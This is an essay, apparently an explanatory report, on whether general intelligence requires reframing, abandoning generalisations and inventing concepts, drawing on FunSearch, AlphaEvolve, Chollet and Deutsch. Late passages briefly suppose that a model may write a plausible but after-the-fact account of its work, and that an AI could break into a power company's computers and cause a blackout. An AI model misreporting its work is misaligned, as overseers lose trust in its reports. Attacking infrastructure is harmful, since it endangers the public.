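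FunSearch used this method on a problem related to the card game Set, in which three cards form a "set" if they match or differ in the right ways. The problem is to find the largest collection of cards that contains no set. In the ordinary game, which has four features per card, that collection has 20 of the 81 cards. With eight features, the largest known collection had 496 cards, and FunSearch found one with 512. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous method of that general kind, known since 1969, needed 49.

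These results are new, and the method can reframe a problem when a different representation makes for a better program. It may also produce a new concept, but people have to find it in the code. It can't test whether the score is the right one. Zahavy objects that AlphaEvolve improves solutions within a fixed framework and needs a score to guide it, which Einstein didn't have. This describes the method's limits fairly, but a programmer could write a checker that rewards removing a contradiction between two theories.

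### Searching for novelty

If the three changes improve the score only when they are made together, a search that keeps only improvements will throw away the first two. Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist, thinks this problem is normal for ambitious goals. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) explains his view that the stepping stones to a great result often don't resemble it. YouTube, for instance, began as a video dating site. Stanley therefore recommends searching for whatever is new and ignoring the goal.

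*Novelty search*, which he developed with Joel Lehman, scores each result by its average distance from the most similar earlier results. They tested it on simulated robots in a maze where the direct route towards the exit leads into a dead end. Rewarding robots for getting close to the exit produced a solution in three of 40 runs, while rewarding them for ending up somewhere new produced a solution in 39 of 40. But a maze has a limited number of places to go, whereas the number of possible new theories is unlimited and almost all of them are useless.

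A 2024 definition of *open-endedness* by Tim Rocktäschel's team at Google DeepMind addresses part of this problem. An open-ended system must keep producing things that an observer can't predict, but that become more predictable as the observer studies more of the system's history. Random noise fails because studying it doesn't make it more predictable, and a ticking clock fails because the observer can soon predict it completely. A science that keeps developing would pass, but so might an endless series of elaborate board games, even if nobody wanted to play them.

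Novelty search would mainly help with reframing and with giving up a generalisation, since it keeps approaches that look worse by the current measure. Rowing the missionary and the cannibal back to the starting bank is an example. But novelty search doesn't provide a way to recognise a good concept. Budd and Scarfe similarly argue that creativity needs constraints that come from understanding a subject, and that today's systems mostly depend on people to provide those constraints.

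### Simulated worlds

Zahavy's own remedy is a *world model*, a system that predicts how a scene will change. He thinks video generators such as Google's Veo show an apple falling only because unsupported objects usually fall in their training clips. Genie, another Google system, lets a user act inside the world it generates. Zahavy hopes later versions with consistent physics will let a model try thought experiments, such as cutting the cable of a lift.

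Einstein's lift shows how far a model could get with a simulator. A simulator built on the physics of 1907 would correctly show that everything in a falling lift floats, which might suggest a useful reframing in which the falling passenger is treated as being at rest. But the model might then test what happens when a light shines across the lift. In a lift accelerating upward, the light would hit the far wall slightly lower than where it started, because the floor moves up while the light crosses. In a lift standing on the ground, the simulated light would go straight across, because the wave theory of the time included no effect of gravity on light. These results would count against the equivalence principle, but Einstein kept the principle and concluded that gravity must bend light.

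Learning from video wouldn't solve this. Gravity bends a beam of light crossing a two-metre-wide lift by less than the width of a proton, which no camera would record. A world model can help someone notice what an existing theory implies, but it can show that the theory is wrong only if the data it learned from contains evidence against it. Zahavy doesn't report a test of whether a model with a simulator forms better hypotheses than one without.

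### Learning after deployment

A model with fixed parameters starts each new conversation without the concepts it invented in the last one. Notes can partly make up for this, as we see from the higher scores on ARC-AGI-3 with better memory. But a model has to find and reread its notes each time, whereas the small model of Abdulsalam and colleagues had its shortcuts built in and could combine them with others.

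Updating a model's parameters after deployment would help with the stage of concept invention after the first idea, when people reuse a concept until it becomes a basis for further ones. It could also make a model's reduced confidence in an old rule last beyond one conversation. It wouldn't supply the first idea, and training a model on its own mistakes could reinforce them. Cai and colleagues also point to studies in which new specialised training made models lose earlier knowledge and reasoning skills.

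Researchers could measure the benefit of updating a model's parameters as it works by giving two copies of the model the same long series of problems, in which a concept from the early problems makes the later ones much easier. One copy would only keep notes, and the other would also update its parameters. The series should include a rule that works for the first hundred problems and then fails, to test whether the copy that learns more from its successes also has more trouble abandoning the rule.

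## Does general intelligence require these abilities?

Some researchers would call a model generally intelligent if it could learn any job a competent adult can learn, even if it never invented a concept. Others would say it lacked the most important part of general intelligence. They disagree because they mean different things by the term. People who argue that general intelligence requires reframing problems and inventing concepts appeal to its definition, to what science needs, or to how children learn. Some of these arguments support a stronger requirement than others.

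### Everything that human minds can do

The argument from definition is that general intelligence covers everything human minds can do, and human minds have invented new concepts, so a generally intelligent system must be able to invent them too. The conclusion follows from the premises, and nobody disputes that people have invented concepts. But "human minds" could mean the greatest minds in history or the mind of a typical adult.

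Hassabis's standard is the greatest humans, but his company has also used a lower one. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes a 2025 Google DeepMind statement that describes AGI as "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". If AGI only has to match humans at "most" tasks rather than "everything", the argument fails, since inventing concepts could be one of the tasks left out.

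The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, wrote that a program lacking even one cognitive ability characteristic of people would by definition not be an AGI (Oxford Martin School, 2012, abridged). An ability that only a few people in each century display might not count as characteristic of people, but Deutsch thinks everyone has it.

### Science that keeps going

The argument from science is that research can't continue indefinitely without new concepts. Scientists can do a lot with the concepts they have, but results that build on earlier results eventually become too long to state without new names. Suppose each new idea uses the previous one twice. After 50 steps, writing the latest idea in the original terms would take 2⁵⁰ symbols, or about a quadrillion. A computer with a million times more memory could manage only 20 more steps. So even a very powerful machine would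 come to need new concepts in any science that keeps building on itself.

This doesn't mean that every generally intelligent system has to invent new concepts. A physics department needs a new concept now and then, but most of its members will never produce one. A model could do all the department's other work and leave inventing concepts to people. But an AI that carried on research without people would have to invent them itself or eventually get stuck.

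### What every child does

Humans rarely faced problems harder than making a spear as they evolved, yet their descendants built moon rockets. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, concludes that generality should be judged by how much something learns rather than how much it knows. Learning that goes so far beyond its starting point seems to require new concepts, and Carey's work on counting suggests that children form new concepts before they start school.

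Deutsch argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that even imitation takes some invention. Suppose a child watches an adult cut a groove in a piece of wood and put dry kindling in it. To copy this usefully, she has to guess that the adult wants a fire and how each action helps to make one. Her first guesses will mostly be wrong, so she also has to criticise and replace them. Deutsch takes this account from the philosopher Karl Popper, who called the two steps conjecture and refutation. Deutsch thinks children learn language the same way.

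One objection is that adults give children most of their concepts ready-made, along with the words for them, and a language model gets far more concepts from its training text in much the same way. But a new employee still has to work out what her colleagues mean by a "difficult" client when no manual defines it, and a model that couldn't do this would have trouble in many ordinary jobs. This seems the most convincing of the arguments, though it supports only the requirement that a general learner be able to form a useful concept nobody has defined for it, even if the concept isn't new in history.

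### Chollet's measure

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Since developers can buy skill with enough training data, he counts practice against a system, along with any built-in knowledge. Each task contributes roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

The evaluator chooses a range of tasks, weights each by how much it matters, and takes the average.

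The last three quantities are fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. *Priors* are the part of that program that the system's starting state already supplies. If the program takes 1,000 bits and the starting state supplies 100, the priors are 0.1. *Experience* is the relevant information from training that is still new to the system when it arrives. If a slow learner needs the same lesson several times, each repetition counts until it has learned the lesson. *Generalisation difficulty* is the part of the task-solving program that would still be missing given both the system's starting state and the shortest program that does perfectly in training.

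The table compares three learners that reach the same skill. The numbers are invented.

| Learner | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Slow | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Solution built in | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third system performs as well as the others but gets no credit, because it had nothing to learn.

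Chollet also explains why the shortest rule that fits past data can fail on new data. Suppose a point at −0.75 on a line is labelled "false" and another at 0.15 is labelled "true". A very short rule is that everything above zero is true. If a new point at −0.1 turns out to be true, the rule fails. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. So a learner that may have to give up a generalisation needs to keep some of the data that the generalisation seemed to make unnecessary.

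The formula has no term for inventing concepts, so whether general intelligence requires it depends on the chosen tasks. Chollet uses tasks within human experience and says a fair comparison with people should cover what a typical human can learn. Many of these tasks require some reframing and a willingness to drop rules, and some require forming a simple concept. Founding a science would matter only if the evaluator included it as a task and gave it a high value, which Chollet says is a subjective choice.

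### Deutsch on explanations

Deutsch thinks the ability to create new explanations separates people from every other known thing, and would separate an AGI from every other program. In his view, an ape can learn a useful behaviour without understanding its purpose. He expects machines to create explanations eventually, because the laws of physics allow a computer with enough time and memory to simulate anything a brain does.

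Deutsch contrasted general intelligence with chess programs. Since Alan Turing's first design in 1948, programmers have improved these programs by increasingly narrowing the search to moves likely to reach a fixed goal. A general intelligence could also play for the most interesting position, refuse to play, or invent a new game. In his view, goals are ideas like any others, and a thinker creates and revises them during the search. He therefore expected that developers would have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

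*David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes a passage from the full essay that gives another reason. Suppose a programmer lists the explanations of dark matter that she would accept. If the program produces one of them, it hasn't created a new explanation, because she had already thought of it.

This is a good argument against using a list, but a test doesn't need one. The proof checker Lean can accept a proof that nobody had imagined, and an astronomer can measure the bending of starlight without knowing which theory will predict it correctly. Developers kept training models towards testable objectives, and these models can form, test and replace explanations of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. That counts against Deutsch's prediction, at least for small explanations. He could reply that somebody else designed the games and their goals.

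It is also hard to tell from behaviour who is creating explanations. In the interview *David Deutsch*, Patel describes a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps on a door handle to open the door, without having seen anyone do it that way. He suggests that the cat made a conjecture and tested it. Deutsch answers that the cat's genes supply a very sophisticated program that also works in new surroundings. His example of real creativity is telling a scary story about a wolf, which no animal can do. Language models can do this easily, so he would need some other sign to distinguish them from people.

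### Useful work and strange minds

The economic definition, which OpenAI uses in its charter, says an AGI is a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it solves quantum gravity* mentions a cruder version, the ability to generate up to $100 billion in profit. Most paid work doesn't require inventing the kind of concepts that start a new science, but it does require some reframing. For example, a buyer whose usual supplier becomes unreliable has to notice and change her habits. New concepts create enormous economic value over the long run, but a system could meet the charter's definition while leaving their invention to people, because it only has to outperform humans at most work.

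Chilson and Schwitzgebel, building on the philosopher Susan Schneider's work, reject the idea of a single scale from narrow to general intelligence. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. They think any way of combining performance across these goals and environments into one score is arbitrary. Suppose a model scores 95 out of 100 for solving problems by known methods and 10 for inventing concepts, while a person scores 60 and 30. The model scores higher overall, 52.5 to 45, if the two abilities count equally, but the person scores higher, 36 to 27, if invention counts for 80% of the total, and neither weighting is obviously correct.

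They also ask why humans should set the standard, since apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling. Chollet agrees that generality is a matter of degree, but thinks people can measure it meaningfully only against a human range of tasks.

The table shows how these definitions apply to the three abilities.

| Definition | Reframing | Giving up a generalisation | Concept invention |
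|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis: every human capacity, at the highest level reached | Required | Required | Required |
| Deutsch: creating new explanations | Required | Required | Required |
| Chollet: learning human tasks efficiently | Required in modest form | Required in modest form | Required in modest form |
| Economic: outperforming people at most valuable work | Required in modest form | Required in modest form | Not required |
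| Chilson and Schwitzgebel: achieving many goals in many environments | Not required | Not required | Not required |

In the last row, each ability would make a system more general, but no single one is a condition for counting as general.

### Most people never found a science

If founding a science were necessary, nearly every adult would fail, yet people routinely call ordinary adults generally intelligent.

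One reply is that the right comparison is with humanity as a whole. That fits Hassabis's standard, by which no individual human is generally intelligent. But humanity produced its concepts over thousands of years, with billions of people and a growing stock of books and instruments, so the fair counterpart would be a large population of models that could work for a long time and build on each other's results. A single model's failure in an afternoon is weak evidence of what such a population could do.

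Deutsch replies that everyone has the capacity, even if few use it. He thinks prehistoric people already had it, because they couldn't have learned language without it, yet almost nobody invented anything for hundreds of thousands of years. In his account, their cultures trained children to conform so thoroughly that they grew up unable to consider anything new. But if a capacity can go unused for that long, failing to invent something doesn't show that a person or machine lacks it.

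Patel challenged Deutsch on this, citing a survey in which 21–24% of Americans couldn't do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether these people could really create a theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, except in cases such as brain damage, the difference lies in culture and interests, in "software" rather than hardware. He compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin, but not enough to learn it. Patel objected that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8, which is hard to explain by culture. Deutsch suggested that parents might be responding to a trait researchers haven't identified.

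Even if Deutsch is right about people, his answer makes it hard to exclude machines. A computer can run any program that fits in its memory, so a developer could also say her model only needs different software. To say that the person has the ability and the model doesn't, Deutsch has to point to something the person's mind already does.

The most plausible requirement is the everyday form of the ability, such as a child working out what an adult is trying to do or a driver forming the idea of rush hour. Almost everybody does things like this, so requiring it would not exclude ordinary people. But this requirement is also much easier for a machine to meet than a requirement to invent a new theory of gravity.

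### Does it matter how a system gets there?

A machine might produce a new concept by testing an enormous number of candidates, though some people would refuse to call this creativity. In a LessWrong discussion of Deutsch's essay *Creative blocks*, one reader replies that creativity must itself be a kind of search. He cites the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no search method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems, and concludes that there is no shortcut.

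But nobody has to solve all possible problems. Chollet takes the theorem to mean that learners need assumptions about their data, and he thinks people learn some things quickly because of assumptions they are born with. Even if search is unavoidable, some searches can be far shorter than others. Deutsch also describes the quest for understanding as a search, though one with no objective fixed in advance.

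The method used to make a discovery doesn't affect whether the result is true. Mathematicians can accept the theorems proved in 2026 without settling whether the proofs contain new concepts. The method matters more for predicting what the system will do next. Suppose one system needs to test a million theories to find a good one, and another needs to test 20. If a program can check a theory in a second, the first system finishes in about 12 days. If each check requires a one-day experiment, the first system needs more than 2,700 years, while the second needs 20 days.

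Chollet points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it. A chess program may have no such ability, because its programmers did the learning. Similarly, a new theory from a machine would be stronger evidence of general intelligence if the machine had found it without much help and could go on to work in an unrelated field.

A method can also differ from a human's without being worse. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss image classifiers that are usually accurate but sometimes make mistakes no person would, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. They compare such systems to animals that evolved flight separately, with different wings. People have odd failures too, such as optical illusions, and nobody treats these as proof that humans lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a single answer from a model,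 whether foolish or brilliant, can't show whether it has the abilities discussed here.

### Which requirements came first?

Critics of AI sometimes set a new requirement as soon as a machine meets the old one. People once saw chess as one of the highest achievements of human intellect, but they considered it weaker evidence of intelligence after computers mastered it. Chollet quotes the writer Pamela McCorduck, who described a "chorus of critics" responding to each success by saying that it wasn't thinking. Chollet thinks some of their objections were valid, because the success often showed the intelligence of the programmers rather than of the program.

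Several requirements in this debate predate the results people now use them to judge. Deutsch had made new explanations his criterion by 2012, and Chollet published his definition in 2019. Well before the proofs of 2026, Hassabis said he had always regarded inventing hypotheses as a benchmark for AGI. His test, which uses a model that knows only the science of 1911, also sets a fixed standard, though nobody has run it properly. However, his wording has shifted between conjectures, questions and concepts.

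The most specific requirement comes from a conversation between Deutsch and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates to 24 September 2025. Altman asked about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch said that this would convince him. He wants the explanation as well as the theory because he thinks human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations.

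Records made during the work would be better evidence than the model's own account, because a model can easily write a plausible story afterwards. Chandrasekaran's work with GPT-6 Astra doesn't meet the requirement, because physicists haven't accepted it as a solution and a person directed the research.

A new test of the same ability can be fair, since developers can train for a published benchmark. Changing the required ability after a system has demonstrated it is harder to defend. Deutsch's criterion has stayed the same, but he believes that no fixed test can capture it and that people will know an AGI when they see one. Two people who accept his definition could therefore disagree about the same model, with no agreed way to settle the question.

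### Dangerous without being general

Even if general intelligence requires these abilities, a system without them could be dangerous. Heninger, who doubts that an ordinary computer can have general intelligence at all, warns that such a system could combine the methods of the most capable and terrible people of the past, and do so better than they did. Schneider expects AI to exceed people in some respects and fall short in others, and warns that anyone waiting for it to become humanlike may be caught off guard. For example, a system could cause a blackout by using known techniques to break into a power company's computers.
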